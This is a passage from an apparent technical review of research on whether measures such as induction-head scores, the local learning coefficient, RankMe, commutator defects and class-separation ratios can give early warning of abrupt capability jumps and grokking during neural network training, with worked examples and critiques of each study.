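*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task. Inserting this representation into a model can make it perform the task without useful examples.

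Removing induction heads initially seemed to reduce few-shot accuracy. But some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

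The score based on tokens 50 and 500, however, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier result therefore holds for that score but not for few-shot learning. Todd, Li and colleagues had already found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that some heads important for few-shot tasks do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

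The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a step towards the more complex mechanism. If so, induction heads could be a precursor of much later few-shot ability, even though they can't be used to predict the improvement in copying.

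Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need to learn to copy before they can learn in context. They trained one model with a billion parameters in the usual way, and another with a loss that excluded every token it could have predicted by continuing a repeated pair. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, and with them much of the training signal for copying. At step 5,000, the altered model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary one. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

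The altered model never went through the abrupt formation of induction heads. Only one of its 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80% at any point, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet the altered model began to learn few-shot tasks that require more than copying at about the same time as the ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, its final accuracy over 34 tasks was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. The altered model also developed function-vector heads.

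The altered model still had weak induction, so the experiment does not rule out some role for induction. Accuracy on several tasks was also low in both models. But this kind of few-shot learning evidently does not require the abrupt jump. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the in-context learning score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared too.

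Some evidence suggests a closer link between induction heads and in-context learning in smaller models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) identified the training examples that most influenced induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive, such as passages of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. Withholding the most influential examples, up to 10% of the training set, made the heads form later, and repeating those examples made them form earlier. Doing the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen examples had no such effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads.

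Chen and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that the choice of data affects both the heads and in-context learning. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in some other way, so the experiment does not establish that the heads are the cause. The models were also smaller than those in which Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter little for few-shot tasks.

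The dispute affects how useful induction heads would be as an early warning of few-shot learning. In an ordinary Pythia run, an alarm based on them would go off about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads appear, but few-shot accuracy would already be starting to rise. In the altered model, an alarm that required many strong induction heads would never go off, even though the model would still learn the few-shot tasks.

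## What does the local learning coefficient detect, and does it lead or follow?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how many ways a network's weights can vary near a solution without raising the loss. Researchers can estimate it for almost any network, and unlike restricted loss or the scores that identify induction heads, it doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism. Researchers have used it to find real changes that the loss curve doesn't show, but most of the evidence suggests that it changes together with behaviour rather than well before it.

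### How much room is there around a solution?

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is lowest at w = 0. If the loss is w² and may rise by at most a small tolerance ε, w can range from −√ε to √ε, a width of 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4).

| Tolerance ε | Width if the loss is w² | Width if the loss is w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
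| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100, the range becomes 10 times narrower for w² but only about 3 times narrower for w⁴. The LLC is the exponent of ε, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. If the loss does not depend on w, the range never narrows and the LLC is 0.

With many weights, the width becomes a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

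V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. When each weight adds its own term to the loss, the exponents add up. For a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If a network had d weights that all mattered in the way w² does, its LLC would be d/2. Doubling the LLC therefore gives a rough count of the weights that are effectively in use.

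The LLC measures how quickly the valley around a solution narrows as the loss tolerance shrinks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) advises against picturing it as the valley's width. A loss of 100w² has a valley ten times narrower than that of w² at every tolerance, yet both have an LLC of 1/2 because their valleys narrow at the same rate. Unlike the LLC, curvature, the usual measure of flatness, is 100 times greater for 100w² than for w², and it cannot distinguish w⁴ from a weight that has no effect, because it is zero for both.

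A neural network's weights can move in many directions without changing its output. Lakkapragada (2025) gives an example in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Classical statistics assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different model, so its results don't hold for these networks. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, covers such models and is the source of the local learning coefficient.

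### Estimating it with a random walk

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions. The standard estimator instead samples weight settings near a checkpoint w* and records how much higher their loss is on average:

estimated LLC = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The samples come from a random walk that starts at w*. Each step combines a small move towards lower loss, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the walk can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

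The cases with one weight show why this gives the right number. Without the pull, the walk visits each value of w in proportion to exp(−nβ · loss). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

The estimate also depends on the strength of the pull. For a loss of w², a pull as strong as the loss's own effect on the walk halves the estimate to 1/4, which is the correct value for w⁴. If the pull is too weak, the walk may escape to a better solution, and the estimate can become negative because the samples have a lower loss than the starting point. Hoogland and colleagues also found that estimates exploded when the move towards lower loss was too large, and did not settle before the walk ended when the steps were too small. Settings that worked on a final checkpoint could fail on an earlier one.

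Lakkapragada tested the estimator on models whose LLC is known. One was a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs, whose true LLC is 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its coefficients were 87.3 and 0.43, about 13% and 14% too small. For polynomials with d + 1 coefficients, the LLC should be about d/2, but the estimates were lower.

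High powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so their coefficients barely affect the loss, and a short random walk cannot distinguish a very weak effect from none. This is a likelier explanation than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can give the same function when the inputs cover only a narrow interval, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. Since the walk can miss weak effects, comparisons between checkpoints measured with the same settings are safer than absolute values.

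Using the estimator during training is harder to justify. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. Some directions still lead downhill, so we would expect the random walk to follow them. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the pull strong enough, but they say that why this works is an open problem. LLC estimates over training are therefore empirical measurements, and the theory does not guarantee what they mean.

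### Why one solution can replace another

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability and updates all of them as examples arrive. After n examples, a setting near a solution keeps much of its probability only if its average loss is within about 1/n of that solution's loss. The volume of such settings is roughly n^(−λ), from the definition of the LLC. The total probability around a solution with average loss L is therefore roughly proportional to

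e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

Taking the logarithm and changing its sign gives the main terms of Watanabe's free-energy formula:

F = nL + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy F has the most probability. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the LLC term grows only with its logarithm. With few examples, a simple solution can win despite its higher loss. With more examples, a more accurate but more complex solution overtakes it. Two solutions have equal free energy when

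n / ln n = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

Suppose the second solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 10. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the switch comes at about n = 9,100. The odds change quickly around that point:

| Examples n | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19,000 to 1 for the first solution |
| 9,000 | 3 to 1 for the first |
| 9,100 | About even |
| 9,500 | 30 to 1 for the second |
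| 10,000 | 2,700 to 1 for the second |

The learner's predictions therefore change abruptly, although neither solution has changed. This also suggests how structure can appear during learning and later vanish, since the solution favoured at one sample size can be replaced by another at a larger one. But the formula would be hard to use for forecasting because it requires the loss and LLC of the second solution, which someone watching a network at the first solution does not have.

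The result carries over to gradient training only by analogy. A network in training has one setting of its weights at a time, and gradient descent changes it in small steps. It may stay near a worse solution long after a Bayesian learner would have abandoned it, because no easy path leads to the better one. The formula also depends on the number of examples, n, rather than the number of training steps. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so n never changes. The formula can then rank the solutions but can't predict when the network will move from one to another.

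Hoogland and colleagues cite some evidence for the analogy from experiments on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Both Bayesian inference and gradient training moved rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for similar changes in transformers.

### Stages in two small transformers

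The experiments used a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained on a regression task. Each regression input contains pairs of values x and y related by a hidden linear rule, with some noise. The rule differs between inputs, so the transformer has to infer it from the pairs and then predict y for a new x.

The researchers smoothed each model's LLC curve and looked for points where it levelled off. They used these points to divide training into stages, then measured what changed during each one.

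| Model | Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 2 | 900–6,500 | Starts using token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
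| Regression | 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the example pairs |
| Regression | 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the pairs |
| Regression | 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones |
| Regression | 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Continues in the same way, and weights collapse in more of the network |
| Regression | 5 | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

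The first four language-model stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, and all five regression stages appeared in five further runs. This consistency is good evidence that the LLC detects something real. In the third and fourth regression stages, the model became less robust while its performance on typical inputs kept improving, so an ordinary test would not have shown the loss of robustness. The LLC fell markedly during these stages, while many weights in the layers that rescale activations went to zero and the output stopped depending on many other weights.

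Curvature measures missed three of the four stage boundaries in the regression model. They depend mainly on the steepest directions, whereas the LLC also reflects the many directions that have little effect on the loss. However, two of the four boundaries were already clear in the loss curve, so finding those two did not require the LLC.

An earlier sign of the induction circuit appeared during the language model's second stage. An attention head writes its output into activations that later heads can read, and Hoogland and colleagues used the weights to calculate how strongly one head reads what another has written. By this measure, the heads that would become previous-token and induction heads were beginning to work together before step 6,500, at least 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. The researchers report that this happened before any measurable change in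 outputs or attention patterns.

This is a promising precursor, but it measures particular heads rather than the LLC, and the researchers identified those heads from the finished circuit. The future induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads fell only in later stages, so an early rise may not have been enough to identify the right pairs.

The LLC fell during the third stage, before most of the improvement in in-context learning. The fall began at step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the fourth stage, so someone watching the curve might have treated it as a warning, but they would not have known what it meant. In the regression model, the LLC rose while in-context learning developed and fell later, when the model became less robust.

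The stage boundaries were also easier to find afterwards than they would have been during training. The smoothing used measurements from later in training, and a levelling-off is recognisable only after the curve has started changing again. Its position also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how close to flat the curve has to be. In three of the five language-model runs, the method split the last stage into further stages. The researchers drew no conclusions from these extra stages because the late estimates were noisy. The extra stages may be false alarms, or they may correspond to changes that nobody has identified.

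### Does the LLC move before a network groks?

Cullen and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53, with 100 random seeds. They estimated the local learning coefficient from the training examples alone. It rose to a peak during the plateau and then fell, closely mirroring the loss on unseen examples. The peak came before accuracy rose.

The LLC's peak leads accuracy, but it does not lead the loss on unseen examples by much. An engineer with held-out data could watch that loss directly, with far less computation. The LLC would be more useful where held-out data is unavailable or does not cover the situations that matter. The researchers' measure of curvature also peaked before generalisation, so the LLC had no clear advantage as an early sign. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling while curvature rose. The published curves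 are averages over all the seeds, so it is hard to judge how much warning the peak would give in a single run.

Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the LLC as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one. Their theoretical formulas do not by themselves show that the memorising solution is more complex. With 53 numbers and 1,024 neurons, the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for a general solution that uses every neuron differently. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the memorisation figure assumes a frozen first layer. The general solution's LLC would also be lower if it used fewer distinct neurons. The measured curves are therefore the main evidence for the fall.

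Lakkapragada tried to connect the theory to the length of the delay between memorisation and generalisation. Borrowing from the chemistry of reaction rates, Lakkapragada hypothesised that the logarithm of the delay depends on how much the free energy falls between the two. In 168 runs of modular addition that grokked, the relationship had the expected direction but was weak. In a second test on 60 very small networks that go through several transitions, the direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

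The comparison with chemistry suggests one reason for the weak result. A reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not just on the energy difference between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work. Even a strong relationship could not have been used to forecast grokking, because calculating the fall in free energy requires a network that has already grokked. Lakkapragada computed the LLC only for runs that grokked, although the 332 that did not could have served as negative cases.

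### Rising complexity in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) shows the timing more clearly. It extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and replaces loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the highest possible expected reward.

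Their agent was a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In many episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The grid allowed only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. With one group of settings, the agent typically went through three phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Average LLC estimate |
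|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting cheese along the way where possible | 126 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

As the formula suggests, the agent moved from simple behaviour with high regret to more complex behaviour with low regret. The LLC rose rapidly at each transition, just as regret fell, so it was a good marker of the change but not an early sign of it. The LLC also changed when behaviour barely did, declining gradually during the third phase.

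The LLC also moved in the opposite direction to grokking, where it falls as the network generalises. In the small language model it rose in some stages and fell in another. An alarm triggered only by rises or only by falls would miss some of these transitions, while one triggered by both would also go off during the slow decline in the agent's third phase.

The training settings gave a better forecast. A linear formula predicted the number of steps between the first and second phases to within 9.1%. Its only inputs were how often the cheese could appear anywhere on the grid and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. The researchers fitted the formula to completed runs, so it may not apply beyond the settings they tried.

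Elliott and colleagues also found that the LLC can detect a change that regret misses on the same episodes. They estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where agents in the second and third phases both perform perfectly, so regret cannot distinguish them. The transition between the phases still often appeared as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope, even though it affected performance only in situations those episodes did not include.

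This could matter when developers cannot test every situation in which a model might behave differently. However, the estimates were much noisier, both within and between runs, than those based on all the training situations. The spikes also coincided with the transition, so they are evidence that the measure can detect a transition rather than forecast one.

### Which examples are learned together?

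The same kind of random walk can measure relationships between training examples. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) recorded whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together as the walk varied the weights around a checkpoint. If the losses do move together, counting one example more heavily in training should help the network learn the other.

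The theory predicts when this signal should be strongest. Suppose a Bayesian learner is switching between two solutions, and the probability of the second is q. The switch adds a term to the covariance of the two losses, which measures how closely they vary together:

q(1 − q) · (change in loss on example 1) · (change in loss on example 2)

If each loss differs by 2 between the solutions, this term is 0.04 when q is 1%, 0.36 when q is 10%, and 1 when q is 50%. The signal starts to grow before the switch but peaks halfway through it.

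To check the timing in a network, Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 14 million parameters and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They measured the influence between repeated tokens in different random sequences, which should strengthen as the model learns to continue repetitions. This influence rose sharply as induction heads formed, but it began to rise slightly after the heads' induction scores, which measure the mechanism directly.

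In another experiment, on a model with 3 million parameters, the influence signal strengthened slowly at first and then faster after about step 2,000, while induction heads formed at around step 7,000. The circuit emerged gradually in this model, so the fair comparison is with the start of its development. Comparing the signal with the point at which the heads had formed makes its lead look much longer.

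Lee and colleagues then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order, but for 500 steps they gave tokens that continued a repeated pattern four times their usual weight. The effect depended on when they did this. Early interventions delayed or disrupted the formation of induction heads, and one at steps 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference to the timing. Interventions at around steps 4,000 and 5,000 made the heads form earlier, in some cases at about step 5,000.

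The network's response to the same kind of data had therefore changed before its induction heads would normally have formed. This is causal evidence that the timing of data matters, and it suggests the kind of hidden progress a precursor would need to measure. It does not show that the LLC or the influence signal causes the heads to form, because the researchers changed the training data rather than the geometry. All the runs started from the same weights, so the best time to intervene could differ in runs with different starting weights.

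### What it costs to leave the mechanism out

Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as an alternative to measures such as restricted loss because it can reveal a change before anyone understands the mechanism. This makes it useful for exploring an unfamiliar network. But a change in the LLC does not indicate which ability is developing or whether it is dangerous. Researchers still have to examine the network to learn this, which is the hardest part of giving a warning.

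Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of computation. Doing so at every checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter language model took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with 20 random walks of 200 steps per estimate. With fewer walks, the researchers reduced the time to about two hours per run on Google's specialised AI processors. They found that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedures would take about 200,000 and 2,000 hours for a model with 3 billion parameters, if the same settings still worked.

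The evidence that the LLC gives early warning is weaker than the evidence that it detects changes. Billa's comparison of several signals found no distinct early event in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish a causal link between the geometry and a network's structure or behaviour. Such a link is hard to test because researchers cannot edit the LLC directly, whereas they can delete a frequency or fix an attention pattern. An intervention that changes the LLC also changes the weights, the data or the training procedure, any of which could move the jump without acting through the LLC.

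The LLC of a whole network may also be too coarse to reveal a narrow ability. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in its curve. Later work addresses this by estimating the LLC for individual parts of a network or on selected kinds of data. But choosing the right part or data requires some idea of what to look for, which reduces the advantage of not needing to know the mechanism.

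## Are there signals that work without knowing the mechanism?

Several measures change before a network's behaviour jumps, and researchers can compute them without knowing the network's algorithm. These measures use activations, gradients or weights, and often take little computation. But researchers have tested few of them on training runs without a jump, and several of those they tested changed in those runs too.

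### Counting the dimensions in use

RankMe estimates how many dimensions a network's activations effectively use. A researcher feeds the network a set of inputs and puts the activations in a matrix, one row per input. The matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on describe how far the activations extend in each of several perpendicular directions. RankMe turns these into shares and measures how evenly they are spread:

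p_i = σ_i / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

With four directions, it works like this:

| Singular values | RankMe |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2.8 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the activations extend a little in all four directions, but one direction dominates, so the effective number is close to one. The formula uses no labels, so a researcher interested in one task needs only inputs for that task.

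In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) used RankMe to follow six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model trained on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing numbers, finding the parity of a few bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. Billa counted a combination as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row, and the models learned 142 of them. They usually learned the first five tasks within 2,500 steps. The last three, which Billa calls hard, mostly took thousands of steps.

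RankMe fell sharply for every task in every model between about steps 200 and 1,000, then recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks generally rose only later. The fall was deepest near the output. For modular arithmetic in the model with 25 million parameters, RankMe fell to a minimum of 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last.

Billa compared five measures on the smallest model, using the eight hard combinations that it learned:

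| Measure | What it describes | Changed before the model learned | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions used by activations | 8 of 8 | 1 second |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | 8 of 8, but very noisy | 1 second |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8, but noisy | 6 seconds |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across examples | 3 of 8 | 85 seconds |
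| Local learning coefficient | Room to vary the weights | No distinct event | 11 seconds |

Billa concluded that RankMe was the only reliable precursor of the five.

### Would any early event have passed?

The perfect score is weak evidence, because the collapse comes so early that almost any ability would appear after it. Billa gradually raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps, a routine procedure called warm-up. At the middle level of difficulty, where RankMe scored 100% at all six sizes, no model learned a hard task before step 2,600. The end of warm-up therefore also came before the task was learned in all 18 cases, even though it has no predictive value. The local learning coefficient peaked at around step 400, so it too would have scored eight out of eight under the rule that Billa applied to RankMe.

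A useful precursor should be absent when the ability never develops. The smallest model never reached 50% on the hardest multiplication problems in 100,000 steps, yet its RankMe for multiplication collapsed, as it did in all the other models. Billa left this combination of model and difficulty level out of the precursor rate. Billa measured RankMe once per task rather than once per level, so the same collapse preceded success on the two easier levels and failure on the hardest. This is an imperfect negative case because the model may have been close to succeeding. A model of the same size learned the hardest level at step 84,000 in another run, where Billa froze the layer nearest the output for the first 1,000 steps.

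The depth of the collapse did not help predict timing either. RankMe separated easy tasks from hard ones with 93% agreement, but within each group it predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

The apparent lead also depends on how one scores the ability. Billa repeated the analysis using the log-probability of the right answer. In every hard case at the five sizes tested, this score had already made a quarter of its eventual improvement when RankMe reached its lowest point. Accuracy was then between 0% and 10%, so Billa reasonably declines to call this an ability, but the log-probability was still an earlier sign than RankMe.

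A test on public language models has the same weakness. Billa searched seven extra benchmarks for an ability that models learn late in training and found one, solving logic puzzles about putting things in order. Pythia-2.8B solved none of the puzzles up to step 10,000, then 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe on the puzzle prompts hit its lowest value, 7.8, at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000.

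Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps, which matches the distance from that recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. The gap would be 142,000 steps if measured to 50% accuracy, the standard in the other experiments. The length of the gap mostly reflects how late the ability appeared. An alarm based on the collapse would also have gone off in Pythia-410M, which went through the same collapse at step 32 but whose accuracy on the puzzles peaked at 28% and later fell to 4%.

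Across seven other benchmarks, RankMe ranked the prompts in nearly the same order in Pythia-160M as in Pythia-2.8B, with a correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. Billa sees this as evidence that a small model can be used to predict the geometry of a large one. But RankMe may mostly reflect the prompts instead. In the smaller models, varied passages of general text scored highest, and arithmetic prompts, which all look much alike, scored lowest. A quantity that barely differs between a weak model and a much stronger one is unlikely to be a good measure of what either can do.

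Billa's interpretation of the lowest RankMe values is also doubtful. RankMe for modular arithmetic fell to about 2 at every model size, which Billa links to the circle on which networks place numbers. But the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, which need ten dimensions.

### Could a probe find the answer first?

Billa's linear probes come closer to measuring the ability itself. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a simple classifier to read the next token of the right answer from the model's last-layer activations. At the last checkpoint before a model learned a task, the probe scored higher than the model in every case reported. In the smallest model, for example, the probe scored 81% on copying five tokens when the model scored 0%.

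The two scores aren't directly comparable because the model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe got credit for each correct token. If errors were independent, 81% per token would give about 35% for five tokens, so the scoring difference would explain only part of the copying gap. For two-digit addition in the same model, the probe scored 75% and the model 43%. Under the same assumption, 75% per token would give 56% for a two-digit answer and 42% for a three-digit one, so most or all of that gap could come from the scoring.

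Some of the probe's success may also come from training the probe itself. In a number-comparison task with only three possible answers, probes scored well even on a network with random weights.

### Does the order of two training batches matter?

Curvature signals use the shape of the loss landscape. On a straight slope, two gradient steps end in the same place whichever comes first. On a curved one, the first step changes the gradient for the second. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures this with the commutator defect, which compares a step on batch A followed by batch B with the same two steps in reverse:

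defect = |w_AB − w_BA| / (|step A| · |step B|)

Suppose a single weight w is at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A gives the gradient w − 1, and batch B gives 3(w + 1). Taking A first moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.23. Taking B first moves it to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The results differ by 0.06. Dividing this by the product of the two step sizes from the starting point, 0.1 × 0.3, gives a defect of 2. If neither gradient depended on w, the defect would be zero.

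Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97 and set an alarm to go off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. The models trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² all grokked, with three seeds per operation. In all 12 of these runs, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on unseen examples reached 90%.

The other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, so they show whether the defect also rises without grokking, a check that most of this research lacks. It did rise, to between 30 and 50 times its early value. In the runs that grokked, it eventually rose at least 513-fold, but the two groups overlapped during the plateau. Xu therefore describes the rise as necessary but not sufficient for grokking. Some of the runs that didn't grok may still have partly generalised, because accuracy on these two operations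 could reach as much as 78% without counting as grokking.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the method to two other tasks. SCAN requires a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 sequences has to track how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before generalisation in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that did. The other SCAN run grokked without an alarm.

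The leads were often very long, but the individual runs suggest that the alarm says little about timing. These are the Dyck runs at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | Alarm at step | Generalised at step | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 | 15,500 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
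| 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 | 7,300 |

At the lower learning rate, the earliest alarm came in the run that took longest to generalise. At the higher rate, all three alarms came at step 200, although one run took more than twice as long to generalise as another.

Xu summarises the timing with a power law in which lead time grows slightly faster than the time a run takes to grok. For SCAN the formula is

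lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

and it fits the runs very closely. A close fit is almost guaranteed when alarms come early, because the lead is then nearly the same number as the grokking step. The formula also breaks down for slow runs. For the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began.

Xu reports no false positives on SCAN and Dyck, but this means only that none of the six control runs grokked. Xu does not say how many of them raised an alarm.

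Interventions give a mixed answer on whether the defect helps cause grokking. The table shows roughly when networks generalised after different changes to training:

| Change | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Step 3,200 | Steps 9,500 to 17,500 | Step 2,900 |
| Pushes that raise the defect | No effect | Never | Step 1,500 |
| Repeated small noise | No effect | Step 8,500 | 40% sooner |
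| Removing gradients outside a few main directions | Never | Step 28,500 | Step 4,500 |

Raising the defect clearly helped only on the Dyck task. On SCAN, the improvement from noise was small compared with the variation between ordinary runs. Removing gradients had a more consistent effect, but it also restricts how the weights can move, so it does not isolate the defect. On modular arithmetic, confining training completely to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Partial restriction is more informative, since restricting training to the main directions at 75% strength delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while weaker restrictions to random directions changed the timing by less than 50.

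A second measure did better on control runs. Xu took the last ten sets of weight updates and calculated the gap in strength between their second and third strongest directions. This gap shrank by a factor of 15 or more before grokking in all 12 runs on modular arithmetic. It shrank in only one of 12 controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so the measure may respond to weight decay rather than to approaching generalisation. A harder test would use the two operations that fail to grok even with weight decay.

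### When classes separate before accuracy rises

An engineer can also check whether a network has started to group unseen inputs by their right answers. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, takes activations from just before the final layer and calculates

ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

A class is the set of inputs with the same right answer. ILDR is the squared distance between class centres divided by the squared distance from examples to their own class's centre. If the centres are 4 apart and examples lie 2 from their own centre, ILDR is 16/4 = 4. Golwala's alarm goes off when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

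In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy on held-out data passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. In a single run on combining rearrangements of five objects, it came 14,800 steps before a jump at step 20,200. A much simpler alarm, based on falling weight size, came 12,600 steps before the jump in that run but was late in all the others.

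The lead disappeared when the network had more training data. With 40% of the possible pairs, the alarm came 500 steps after the jump, and with 50% it came at the same time as the jump. Golwala attributes this to the shorter delay between memorising and generalising. The alarm rule probably contributes too, because it takes its starting value at step 3,000, when the network trained on 40% of the pairs generalised. The ratio may already have risen by then.

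An alarm also did not indicate how close the jump was. In five runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. Every ordinary run generalised, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. In one experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value as soon as the alarm went off, and two of three runs had still not generalised by step 20,000.

ILDR requires the correct answers for the held-out examples. Anyone who has them can also calculate held-out loss, but Golwala compared ILDR only with signals from weights and gradients.

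In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) suggest why classes might separate before accuracy rises. They divide a network into an encoder, which produces the final activations, and a readout, the last layer, which turns them into answers. If the encoder improves while the readout still favours the training examples, accuracy on unseen examples can stay flat.

The encoder's critical dimension is the smallest number of randomly chosen directions onto which its activations can be projected while a linear rule still separates the classes at least half the time. A lower number means that the classes are easier to tell apart. On modular addition, rearrangements and sparse parity, the critical dimension fell gradually through training. When it was measured on training examples, roughly 20% to 80% of the fall came before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. When it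 was measured on unseen examples, the range was 5% to 50%, and at the low end an alarm would have very little change to detect.

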